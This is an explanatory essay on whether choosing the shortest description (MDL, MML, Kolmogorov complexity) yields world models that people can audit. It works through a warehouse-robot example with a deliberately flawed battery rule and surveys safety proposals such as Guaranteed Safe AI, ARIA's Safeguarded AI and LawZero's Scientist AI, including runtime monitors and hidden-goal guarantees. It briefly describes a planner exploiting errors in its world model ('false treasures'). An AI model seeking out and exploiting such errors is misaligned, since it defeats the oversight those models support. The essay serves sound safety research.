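# Would choosing the shortest description yield environment models that people can audit?

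## What does it take to audit a model of an environment?

A world model predicts what an environment will do next, given its state or history and an action. An AI system that plans uses one to try out actions before taking any. The idea is older than AI research. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a small model of reality in its head and tests alternatives on it. Programmers wrote the early world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a table, but such models never scaled up to realistic settings. Most world models today are neural networks, which learn from data and which people cannot read.

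A reviewer who has to approve a plan made with a neural network model of the environment can check little besides the model's past performance. One suggested remedy is compression, which means choosing the model with the shortest description among those that account for the data, in the hope that people can audit a compact model. In an audit, people look for errors, omissions and hazards in a model before anyone relies on it. This involves several rather different tasks, and whether compression helps depends on what they require.

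### A robot on a grid

Take a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse of ten cells by ten. Its state has four variables: the column x, the row y, the battery charge from 0 to 100, and whether the robot has a load. It has four actions, one for each compass direction. A programmatic world model holds the dynamics as source code that a person can run, read and edit (some papers call it a code world model). With `BLOCKED` standing for the list of cells that contain a shelf or a wall, the code could look like this:

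```python
MOVES = {"north": (0, 1), "south": (0, -1), "east": (1, 0), "west": (-1, 0)}

def step(state, action):
    x, y, battery, loaded = state
    if battery == 0:
        return state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    if (x + dx, y + dy) not in BLOCKED:
        x, y = x + dx, y + dy
    battery = battery - (2 if loaded else 1)
    return (x, y, battery, loaded)
```

In words, a robot with a flat battery stays where it is. Otherwise it moves one cell, unless a shelf or wall is in the way. The attempt uses one unit of charge, or two if the robot is carrying a load.

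A neural predictor stores the same dynamics in the weights of a neural network. An engineer might encode each state and action as 26 numbers (ten for the column, ten for the row, one each for charge and load, four for the action), pass them through a layer of 64 units, and get 22 numbers that describe the next state. Even this small network has 3,158 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them over thousands of logged moves until the outputs match what the robot did. Usually no single weight corresponds to the shelf in column 4 or to the extra charge used when carrying a load.

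A neural predictor can be very accurate without containing anything like a map. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions between points in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, because it had learned a patchwork of local rules of thumb rather than a consistent street plan. Testing its directions only on the original streets would not have revealed this.

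### Five audit tasks

The auditor's most basic task is to read the model, which means listing its state variables and restating its rules. Anyone who knows a little Python can do this for the robot in a few minutes. The auditor can list the neural predictor's inputs, since an engineer chose them, but there are no rules to restate.

Predicting the model's output by hand requires understanding how the rules combine, as well as knowing each rule. Suppose the robot drives into a shelf. A reader who knows that shelves block movement and that moving uses charge may well predict that the robot loses no charge. In the code it does lose charge, because the subtraction is outside the test for blocked cells. Running either the code or the neural predictor would show what that model predicts in this case, but a person who can only run a model learns about it one case at a time.

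To find a wrong rule, an auditor needs information from outside the model. If the real robot uses 3 units per step with a load but the code has 2, an auditor could predict the code's output perfectly and never suspect the error, because the code is consistent with itself. Only a comparison with the robot's logs, its manual or an engineer's experience would expose it. Readable code gives the auditor a specific place to look and a number to ask the engineer about.

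A missing rule has no place in the code where an auditor could find it. The function includes no people or second robot, and its list of blocked cells never changes. If nobody walked through the aisles while the logs were being recorded, the model fits every record, and testing it against those records will not reveal the omission. A safety officer who cannot program might notice it first by asking where the staff are. So the auditing tasks can't be ranked so that being able to do one means being able to do all those below it.

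The last task is to work out what the model predicts over many steps. If the loaded robot starts with 5 units of charge and drives along a free aisle, its charge goes to 3, then 1, then −1, then −3. The function tests for a charge of exactly zero, which never occurs, so the model predicts that the robot will drive forever. Each line looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone follows the steps from an odd starting charge.

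Sometimes this task is infeasible even with perfect rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the board game Go as an example: its nine rules fit on one page of code, but working out optimal play would take too much computation. Computers can help with smaller cases such as the warehouse, which has at most 20,200 states (100 cells, 101 charge levels, loaded or not). A program could try every action in every state and report any charge below zero, and it could run the same check on the neural predictor. But somebody has to think of checking for negative charge. Explicit rules begin to matter a good deal when an environment has more states than a computer can enumerate, because the check then has to work from the rules themselves.

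### Why safety researchers want models they can check

Errors in a world model are more worrying because a planner tends to hit them more often than it would by chance. It searches for the actions with the best predicted result, so it is drawn to actions that the model mistakenly rates too highly. Bengio and colleagues call such finds "false treasures", which exist only in the model. In the warehouse, a planner set to minimise charging stops would exploit the model's false prediction that a loaded robot with an odd charge never needs one.

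In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues built a safety proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI around this point. It has three components. A world model gives a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification gives one of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the robot, the specification might be that it never stops in front of a fire exit, and the verifier would have to prove that a proposed route satisfies this in every case the model allows.

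A proof of safety "relative to the world model" guarantees safety in the real world only if the model is accurate. Given the code above, a verifier could prove that a loaded robot starting with 5 units of charge will drive past a fire exit two cells away and reach the far end of the aisle. The real robot would run out of charge within three cells, quite possibly in front of the exit. The warehouse would be unsafe even though the proof was valid, so somebody has to check the model.

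The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, took up the idea in a programme that Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. In the original plan, AI assistants would help people write and review world models and spot-check sample trajectories. The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the task no longer seemed worthwhile. His successor, Nora Ammann, rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. The £18 million once meant for machine learning now goes to an open-source toolkit for formal modelling and proof, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The programme's applications start with cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing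 eight projects with £22 million. ARIA also dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, a category that would include a warehouse robot, though existing projects of that kind continue. In one, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes.

In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans have to understand and audit. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model while the system runs. These could help reviewers find wrong rules and missing rules, the two tasks where reading alone helps least. However, they are goals of the programme, and Ammann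 does not report trials showing that reviewers catch more errors with them. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those in epidemiology, she also expects that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, and a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 in response to a different worry, that capable agents acquire goals nobody gave them. The system would explain and predict but not act. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that fit well and have short descriptions. The other part, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system could also block another AI's plans if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The researchers expect the theories to be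 interpretable, since science also favours compact causal explanations. They expect the inference machine's quick answers to remain generally opaque unless a user keeps asking for more detailed explanations. An auditor would also have to review many weighted theories, which is harder than reviewing one program.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build such a system. The system is still being built, and in July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. That month, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also presented a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In the paper's design, a neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability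 that statements in ordinary language are true, and a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that support an answer. The system blocks an output if releasing it, rather than giving no answer, would raise the predicted odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set amount.

In this design, people specify the harmful event and audit what is open to inspection, which is the Explainer's chains of statements and the code that surrounds the Predictor. The probability of each statement in a chain comes from the Predictor, so a reader can follow the argument but cannot see why the network gives a step its probability. Bengio and colleagues grant that some of what the network has learned may never be put into words. Their theorem concerns hidden goals, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that it does not cover one-off honest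 mistakes. The paper also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The theorem therefore gives no assurance against a battery rule that is wrong because the logs were poor. ARIA's programme at least assigns this problem to human reviewers, while the Scientist AI argument sets it aside.

### Two ways of finding a readable model

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits numerical data. Suppose an engineer has measured how much power the robot draws at various speeds with various loads. In ordinary regression, the engineer picks the form of the formula in advance, say power = a + b × mass + c × speed, and the computer finds a, b and c. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form. A common method starts with random expressions made from a fixed set of operations, scores each on its fit and length, and repeatedly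 alters and recombines the better ones. The result might be power = 40 + 0.6 × mass × speed. An engineer can check whether a formula like that makes sense. It implies that a robot at rest draws 40 watts, which is plausible if its electronics stay on.

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from examples, rules or a specification. It suits environments with objects, conditions and discrete events, which a single formula handles badly. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, use a language model to write the transition function. A person first declares the state variables, the actions, the rules in plain language, and some invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. The framework accepts the function if it has the right form and runs on a set of test states without breaking an invariant.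 A second language model can also review the function against the rules. The researchers call an accepted program "verified", but they make clear how little this guarantees. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, but none was correct in every branch. For the warehouse, the invariant "charge is never below zero" would catch the battery fault, provided the test states included a loaded robot with one unit of charge left.

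### Accuracy, cost and legibility

Three measures can be used to compare these models with neural predictors, and the most familiar is accuracy. Transition accuracy is the share of sampled steps on which a model predicts the next state correctly. A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If a model errs with probability ε on each step, independently of the others, a rollout of t steps is free of error with probability (1 − ε)^t. At ε = 0.01, that probability is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100.

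Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small simulated worlds with known rules. Their synthesised programs got all 24 rollouts of 20 steps exactly right, while a language model that predicted each next state directly completed none of them. The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because the method applies only where a person can already write the rules down. High transition accuracy also doesn't rule out a serious fault. If the rest of the warehouse code is correct, the battery error first causes a wrong transition in the 100 states where a loaded robot has one unit of charge, about 0.5% of the total. A test on states sampled uniformly would therefore show about 99.5% accuracy, even though every sufficiently long loaded trip from an odd charge would go wrong.

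The effort of finding a model depends on how much data, computation and human labour it takes, and on how many candidates the search has to try. Human labour is easy to overlook. The programs in that experiment needed no training data, but somebody had to supply the rules and the invariants.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow a model and work out what it predicts. It corresponds to the first two audit tasks, reading and predicting by hand. Length is a tempting substitute because a computer can count it, while measuring legibility properly takes experiments with human readers. The claims that a model is short, that people can read it, and that they can find its errors therefore each need their own evidence. For example, the warehouse function is short and most programmers would find it easy to read, but many would probably overlook `battery == 0`.

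## How does choosing the shortest description select a model?

Suppose an engineer has a log of the warehouse robot's moves and several programs that might explain it. The minimum description length principle (MDL) tells the engineer to imagine sending the log to a colleague who knows every state and action in it but none of the next states. The message has two parts. The first states a model H, and the second states the data D with the help of that model, which mostly means listing what the model gets wrong. The engineer should choose the model with the smallest description length, the total number of bits in the message:

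L(H) + L(D | H)

A program that ignores the shelves is short but leaves a long list of errors, while one that stores the log line by line leaves no errors but is about as long as the log. MDL usually selects a program between these two, and which one depends on how the engineer counts the bits.

### Code lengths and probabilities

The counting relies on a correspondence between codes and probabilities. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses a code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split 01011 into a, b, c without commas. Short codewords are scarce in such a code because once 0 stands for a, every other codeword must start with 1. In general, the codeword lengths L(x) must satisfy the Kraft inequality, which requires the sum of 2^−L(x) over all outcomes x to be at most 1.

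The numbers 2^−L(x) therefore behave like probabilities, and the conversion works in both directions. An outcome with probability P(x) gets a codeword of −log₂ P(x) bits, so an event with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits and a nearly certain one costs almost nothing. Applied to both parts of the message, this gives

L(H) + L(D | H) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H) = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D | H)]

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model given the data is the product in brackets divided by P(D), which is the same for every model. So the model with the shortest message is also the most probable, provided the engineer gave each model a prior probability of 2^−L(H). Each extra bit of program then halves a model's prior probability.

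Grünwald argues that using MDL does not require believing in that prior. To critics such as G. Webb, who have asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?", he replies that preferring short models is a strategy for small samples, in which a complicated model can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict badly. For instance, if the true curve is an exponential and the candidates are all polynomials, no candidate is right. MDL selects a low-degree polynomial when there are few points and higher degrees as points accumulate, and the selected curves get closer to the exponential. The length of the selected model therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the environment.

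### A thousand transitions

Suppose a log records 1,000 transitions, each with 8 possible next states. Without a model, each next state takes 3 bits to record, so the log takes 3,000 bits. Program A is 200 bits long and predicts some transitions wrongly. Program B is 350 bits long because it adds the rule that corrects those errors.

For either program, the message must include the number of exceptions, their positions and a correction for each. The number takes 10 bits, which is enough for any value up to 1,000. There are C(1000, k) ways to place k exceptions among 1,000 transitions, so the positions take log₂ C(1000, k) bits. Each correction specifies one of the 7 states that the program did not predict, which takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

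| Message | Program | Number of exceptions | Positions | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 exceptions | 200 | 10 | 138.0 | 56.1 | 404.1 |
| A, 4 exceptions | 200 | 10 | 35.3 | 11.2 | 256.5 |
| B, no exceptions | 350 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

If A errs 20 times, it takes about 404 bits against 360 for B, so the engineer keeps the extra rule. If A errs only 4 times, it takes about 257 bits, so the engineer drops the extra rule, however serious those four cases may be. The choice changes at 15 errors.

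With a longer log, the shortest description can include the rule again. Suppose errors continue at 4 per 1,000 transitions for 10,000 transitions. Program A then has 40 exceptions and takes roughly 700 bits, while B takes 364 (recording the number of exceptions now takes 14 bits). The rule adds 150 bits only once, while A's list of exceptions grows with the log.

In the 1,000-transition log with 4 exceptions, A's total is about 103 bits shorter, which under Bayes' rule would mean odds of about 10^31 to 1 against the program that gets every transition right. Those odds aren't credible. They come almost entirely from the 150 bits used to encode the rule, which amount to giving it a prior probability of 2^−150. Comparing totals is a reasonable way to decide whether the evidence justifies a longer program, but it would be a mistake to report the difference as confidence that the rule is false.

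### How many digits does a parameter need?

Many models also contain measured quantities, such as 40 and 0.6 in the formula for the robot's power draw, 40 + 0.6 × mass × speed. Writing a real number exactly can take infinitely many digits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that a probability density at an exact parameter value is not a probability, so it gives no code length until someone chooses a precision.

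Minimum message length (MML) includes the precision in the optimisation. Chris Wallace and D. M. Boulton introduced it in 1968 to sort objects into classes. *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (2024) traces the later versions, beginning with the exact but unwieldy "strict" MML of 1975. MML uses the same two-part message and is Bayesian from the start, so the modeller supplies a prior for the parameters.

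Say the engineer wants to state the robot's power draw at a standstill, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some spacing w. Halving w adds one bit to the first part of the message. Doubling it moves the stated value further from the best one and lengthens the second part. With n readings whose noise has standard deviation σ, rounding costs n·w²/(24σ²) on average in natural units (one natural unit, or nat, is about 1.44 bits). Minimising −ln w + n·w²/(24σ²) gives

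w = σ √(12/n)

With 100 readings, noise of 2 watts and a prior spread evenly from 0 to 100 watts, the best spacing is about 0.7 watts. Stating the value then takes 7.2 bits, and rounding adds 0.7 bits to the rest of the message. A standard 32-bit number would waste about 24 bits on digits that the readings cannot support. With 10,000 readings, the best spacing shrinks to 0.07 watts, and stating the value takes 3.3 more bits.

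Wallace and Freeman extended this reasoning to k parameters in 1987. Their approximation to the message length, in nats, is

−ln π(θ) + ½ ln |J(θ)| + (k/2) ln κₖ + k/2 − ln p(D | θ)

Here π(θ) is the prior density of the parameters θ, and the last term is the length of the encoded data. J(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Sensitive parameters need more digits, so a larger J means a longer message. The constant κₖ depends on the geometry of the grid of permitted values. It is 1/12 for a single parameter. No optimal value is available in general, so *Granger Causal Inference in Multivariate Hawkes Processes by Minimum Message Length* (2023) uses an approximation. For the standstill figure, the first four terms come to 7.9 bits, the same as the sum above.

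According to *Minimum message length inference of the Weibull distribution* (2022), the formula's result does not change under smooth one-to-one changes of parameters, so people can use a distance in metres or its logarithm, whichever is more convenient. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) writes the prior and precision terms as a penalty on the average fit that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so their influence fades as the sample size n grows.

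### Rissanen's MDL

Jorma Rissanen published the first paper on MDL in 1978. He knew of Wallace's work but, by Grünwald's account, developed his ideas mostly independently, influenced by Kolmogorov's theory of complexity and a model selection criterion by Akaike. In that first version, a model with k parameters and n observations takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus the bits needed to encode the data under the best parameters. Wallace and Freeman's formula approaches the same expression as n grows with k fixed.

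Counting parameters is too crude a measure of a model's complexity. Psychologists have two laws, each with two parameters, that relate a light's intensity x to its perceived brightness y: Stevens' law, y = ax^b, and Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b). Grünwald describes an experiment from 2000 in which Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, with noise, and fitted both laws to them. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials, although it was the wrong law, because it can fit more patterns.

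By 1996 Rissanen had a version that measures this flexibility directly. It replaces L(H) with the parametric complexity, which is calculated by finding the family member that best fits each possible data set of the given size, adding up the probabilities these members assign to their own data sets, and taking the logarithm of the sum. The result does not depend on how the parameters are written.

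This refinement has a drawback for audits, because it scores a whole family of models at once and the message never states a particular member. An engineer can still pick the best-fitting member afterwards, whereas an MML message always contains one model with its parameter values. Grünwald gives the example of evolutionary trees. A weighted mixture of many different trees is almost impossible to interpret, so a biologist who wants insight has to settle on one, and a safety reviewer is in much the same position. MML also minimises the expected length under the modeller's prior, while MDL limits the excess length in the worst case, though in practice they often give similar answers.

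### The shortest program of all

So far the engineer has compared models from a given list. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently considered all possible programs instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. The chance that the record has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in a million.

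Solomonoff applied the idea to prediction. Solomonoff induction does not pick the shortest program. It averages the predictions of all of them, giving a predictor q whose program has ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^−ℓ(q). Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, write the probability of a sequence x as

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x)

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so −log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q). The mixture therefore loses at most ℓ(q) bits compared with the predictor q over a sequence of any length. If a 350-bit program predicts every move of the robot correctly, Solomonoff's mixture loses at most 350 bits in total before its predictions effectively match the program's. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which weights theories by their fit and brevity, has the same basic structure. The bound limits prediction loss but does not guarantee that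 the model is legible.

Neither quantity is computable. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not be above a million bits. Engineers can lower an estimate by finding a shorter program, but they generally cannot show that no shorter one exists, so in practice "the shortest model" means the shortest one found so far. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds that limit. On typical machines, the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

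Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a short program counts as a good explanation even if it takes a billion years to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, weights programs by speed as well as length, so doubling a program's running time halves its weight. Finzi and colleagues instead set a time limit and minimise the description length among programs that meet it.

Finzi and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata show that what a learner with limited computing power extracts can differ greatly from the short rule that produced the data. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a rule with eight entries updates them. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. Although a program of a few lines could reproduce all three of the following automata exactly, the models quickly learned to predict the row under rule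 15, made no progress under rule 30, and improved slowly under rule 54, where they learned a lot of structure.

### How much the language matters

A program's length depends on the reference language, the programming language in which the engineer counts bits. By the invariance theorem, switching between any two general-purpose languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant c, which depends on the languages but not on the string. This is because a Python program, for example, can run on a Lisp machine if we put a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of it. The constant c is roughly the length of such an interpreter.

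The choice of language can change which model is selected, though theorists often conclude that it is unimportant, which is true for very long strings. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, as opposed to tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). A's description was only about 103 bits shorter than B's, so a disagreement of the size he expected could reverse the result. Less reasonable languages can disagree by more. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that for any two strings, one can construct a universal machine that swaps which of them is simpler.

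Even an ordinary choice of format makes a large difference to description lengths on this scale. The short Python function for the warehouse takes about 2,800 bits when stored as plain text at 8 bits per character, nearly as much as a bare list of 1,000 next states. The function would therefore look like a poor explanation of the log, though a more compact notation could express the same rules in far fewer bits.

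The theorem doesn't favor readable models either. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs two-part codes for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, that compress any data set as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant. The same guarantee is available to any class of models that can express every computation, so description length gives no asymptotic reason to prefer Python programs to network weights.

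### A large neural network can have a short code

With limited data, the two-part code may rule out neural networks, because stating millions of weights takes so many bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) tests this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Sending the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits, while sending the weights alone of an accurate network, as 32-bit numbers, takes more than 428 million bits.

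Prequential coding, which never sends the weights, gave a very different result. The sender and receiver both have the images, and they start with identical untrained networks, the same training procedure and the same random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed. Both sides train on those labels, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next batch, so that a label takes few bits if the network considered it likely. Both sides then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process with the next batch. At the end the receiver has all the labels and can train an identical copy of the final network. The whole message took 45,300 bits, about 27% of the length needed without a model, and the network classified 93.3% of new images correctly.

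This way of counting is fair as long as it includes the training procedure, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) makes explicit. A training script is short compared with the data, so by this measure a network with millions of parameters is a good, compact model. But what is compact is the procedure for training the network. A reviewer who opened the message would find a training script and a stream of encoded labels, with no rule about what makes an image a cat or a ship.

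Prequential codes penalise models that learn slowly. In Blier and Ollivier's experiment, the network needed about 1,000 images before it could encode a label in fewer bits than a blind guess, and 5,000 before its total code length was shorter too. For this reason, a network would probably give a longer description of the log of 1,000 robot transitions than program A would. If it did no better than chance on the first 150 transitions, those alone would take 450 bits, more than program A with all 20 exceptions. Short programs give shorter descriptions of small, crisp environments, and the advantage tends to shift towards networks as the data become more plentiful and messier.

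Delétang and colleagues found the same dependence on the amount of data when they did count the weights. Their largest language model, Chinchilla 70B, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Including the model's weights raised the figure to about 14,000%. However, a small transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same text, reached 17.7% with its weights included, so it beat gzip even in a plain two-part code.

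Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, but it also compressed recorded speech better than FLAC, a compressor designed for audio, when the size of its weights wasn't counted. That result has not held up for audio in general. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), FLAC compressed better than text-trained language models in nearly all tests. For example, it shrank 8-bit birdsong recordings about sixfold, while the language models shrank them fourfold. A small program that people designed around the structure of the data can still compress better than a huge general one.

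Recent work has tried to separate the bits that describe the network from the bits that describe the data. A common estimate of the network's share is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same data under the final network. Finzi and colleagues use this estimate but warn that it is not rigorous, because it is a difference between two upper bounds. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, in a code based on the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the difference also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

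*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) constructs an explicit code for the network alone. A student network generates candidate training examples, a teacher network that has learned from real data selects among them, and the code records only the selections. When student and teacher already agree, recording a selection takes almost no bits. The resulting code does not depend on the number of parameters, and among models with equal loss, the larger ones had much shorter codes. Pressure towards short descriptions can therefore favour large networks under such a code. The code is still long by human standards. Qiu and colleagues report about one bit per parameter for language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, or some 125 megabytes for a billion parameters, and all of it records choices among random samples.

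### Restricting the language

Choosing the shortest description favours readable models only if the modeller restricts the reference language to things people can read. Practitioners already restrict it, but for computational reasons. Grünwald recommends description methods that are less expressive than a general-purpose language, so that a computer can find the shortest description. Polynomials are one example, and symbolic regression similarly counts the operators, variables and constants in a formula. However, a restricted language will describe some regularities in the data only at length, or not at all.

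The choice of vocabulary also affects which rules are kept. The extra rule in program B takes 150 bits because the language has to build it from small pieces. If a different language had a ready-made instruction for such cases and the rule took 40 bits, program B would take 240 bits, or 250 with the count of exceptions. That is shorter than A's 257, even though A errs only 4 times. An engineer who expects people in the aisles could add an instruction for them and so keep a rule about people on much less evidence. The engineer has to do this before looking at the log, because anyone who designs the language afterwards can give the observed data a one-bit codeword, which makes the description length meaningless.

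A restricted language can also lead MDL to choose a poor model. MDL works best when some model on the list is close to the truth. Grünwald reports that when none is, MDL can be bad at finding the best approximation. He and John Langford constructed classification problems in which it keeps choosing an overly complex model that predicts poorly, no matter how much data it gets. Few real environments fit exactly into a small vocabulary of readable rules, so an engineer who insists on such a vocabulary is more likely to run into this problem.

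## Why might the shortest model be readable?

Counting bits gives no general reason to prefer readable programs to network weights. In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) argues that there is such a reason when engineers measure length in a language people already know and compress a large, varied body of data. His agenda, "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", aims to build a world model with no agent attached and enough knowledge to help people solve problems such as AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, so a model could count as readable by his standard even if auditing it took years.

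He argues that people understand complicated things through a series of simple steps. The shortest description that reproduces the data exactly states each regularity once, so it should consist of layers of reusable concepts. If engineers measure length in Python, the model has to define any new language it uses through short definitions that start in Python. These definitions add a fixed length, however large the model is.

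### Small steps

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they reason about cells and economies. Ruthenis attributes this to chunking, in which a person understands the parts of something separately and then the whole in terms of those parts. For example, a person can work out how a recession will affect one company without working out how it will affect every other company. Ruthenis infers that the world must have a structure that makes this possible. He also takes the human mind as proof that a powerful world model can be readable, at least to the mind that contains it.

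Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the agenda that this is false in most domains. Experts often cannot explain what they know, such as a scientist's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Science as a whole does proceed mostly through explicit steps, but that may be because it is collective and researchers can pass on only what they can explain. Ruthenis replied that people's explicit concepts still include everything that science and technology have produced.

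Both of them could be right, since a readable model might contain a great deal of knowledge and still predict much worse than an unreadable one. Shah made what he called a wild guess that a readable model drawn from a GPT-10 would be about as useful as a GPT-6, a loss of about four generations of progress.

### Stating each regularity once

Ruthenis likens the shortest lossless description to code that follows the programmers' rule "don't repeat yourself". Suppose a larger warehouse model tests for blocked cells in twelve places. A shorter program defines the test once and calls it in each place. Other functions can then call the functions that use the test, forming a hierarchy.

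If a piece of code has s symbols and occurs n times, and each call takes one symbol, turning it into a function saves about n(s − 1) − s symbols. For a six-symbol test, this is 54 symbols if the test occurs twelve times and 4 if it occurs twice. If it occurs only once, the function makes the program one symbol longer. Compression therefore gives frequent patterns their own functions and leaves rare ones inside longer functions, even when the rare ones are important for safety. For example, `battery == 0` occurs only once in the warehouse code, so it would not get its own function.

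Library learning automates this process. Given programs that solve a set of tasks, it searches for sub-programs worth saving as functions. DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, alternates between solving tasks and compressing the solutions into new functions, which it can use on harder tasks. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual score for a saved function as its size multiplied by the number of programs that contain it, with a correction for functions nested in other functions.

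These systems partly support Ruthenis's argument, because compression does produce reusable functions, but it doesn't give them helpful names. LILO, a 2024 system by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, adds a step in which a language model names and describes the functions found by compression. Strictly minimizing the number of characters would even favor less helpful names, because `b` is shorter than `is_blocked`.

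The shortest model also might not be hierarchical. In the discussion of the last post in Ruthenis's series, a commenter pointed out that if the lowest-level laws of physics are very simple, those laws and a starting state already generate the whole history of the universe, so describing cells or companies as well would only add length. Ruthenis conceded the point, but then argued that nobody can specify the starting state with infinite precision. Because later events depend on ever finer digits of that state, he argued, high-level regularities could save bits after all. He described this reasoning as "pretty raw".

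Cellular automata show the difficulty on a small scale. The short program for rule 54 contains none of the larger structure that Finzi and colleagues' language models learned. High-level concepts shorten a description when the low-level data are noisy or incomplete, or when the program has to run within a time limit. The warehouse log is both noisy and incomplete, since it records cells and charge levels but not molecular motion. The objection therefore counts more against a compressed model of the whole universe than against a model of one warehouse.

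### Which functions do people save?

Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested how people build such libraries. They recruited 60 people online, 30 for each of two experiments, and asked them to rebuild black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants built each pattern from a few basic shapes, using seven operations such as adding one shape to another or reflecting it. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it in later tasks.

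In the first experiment, each of the 14 targets extended an earlier one, so it made sense to save whatever had already proved useful. The second had 16 targets in groups of four, and all four solutions in a group used the same hidden part. The researchers chose the targets so that using this part was always at least as short as building one target from another. Participants therefore gained most by working out what the upcoming targets would have in common.

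Nearly everyone saved helpers. Participants needed an average of 3.9 steps per target in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second, while equivalent programs without helpers took 8.6 and 9.6 operations. The programs without helpers grew longer as the targets got more complicated, but people took roughly the same number of steps. This fits Ruthenis's account of chunking well, because a growing library of helpers kept each new problem small.

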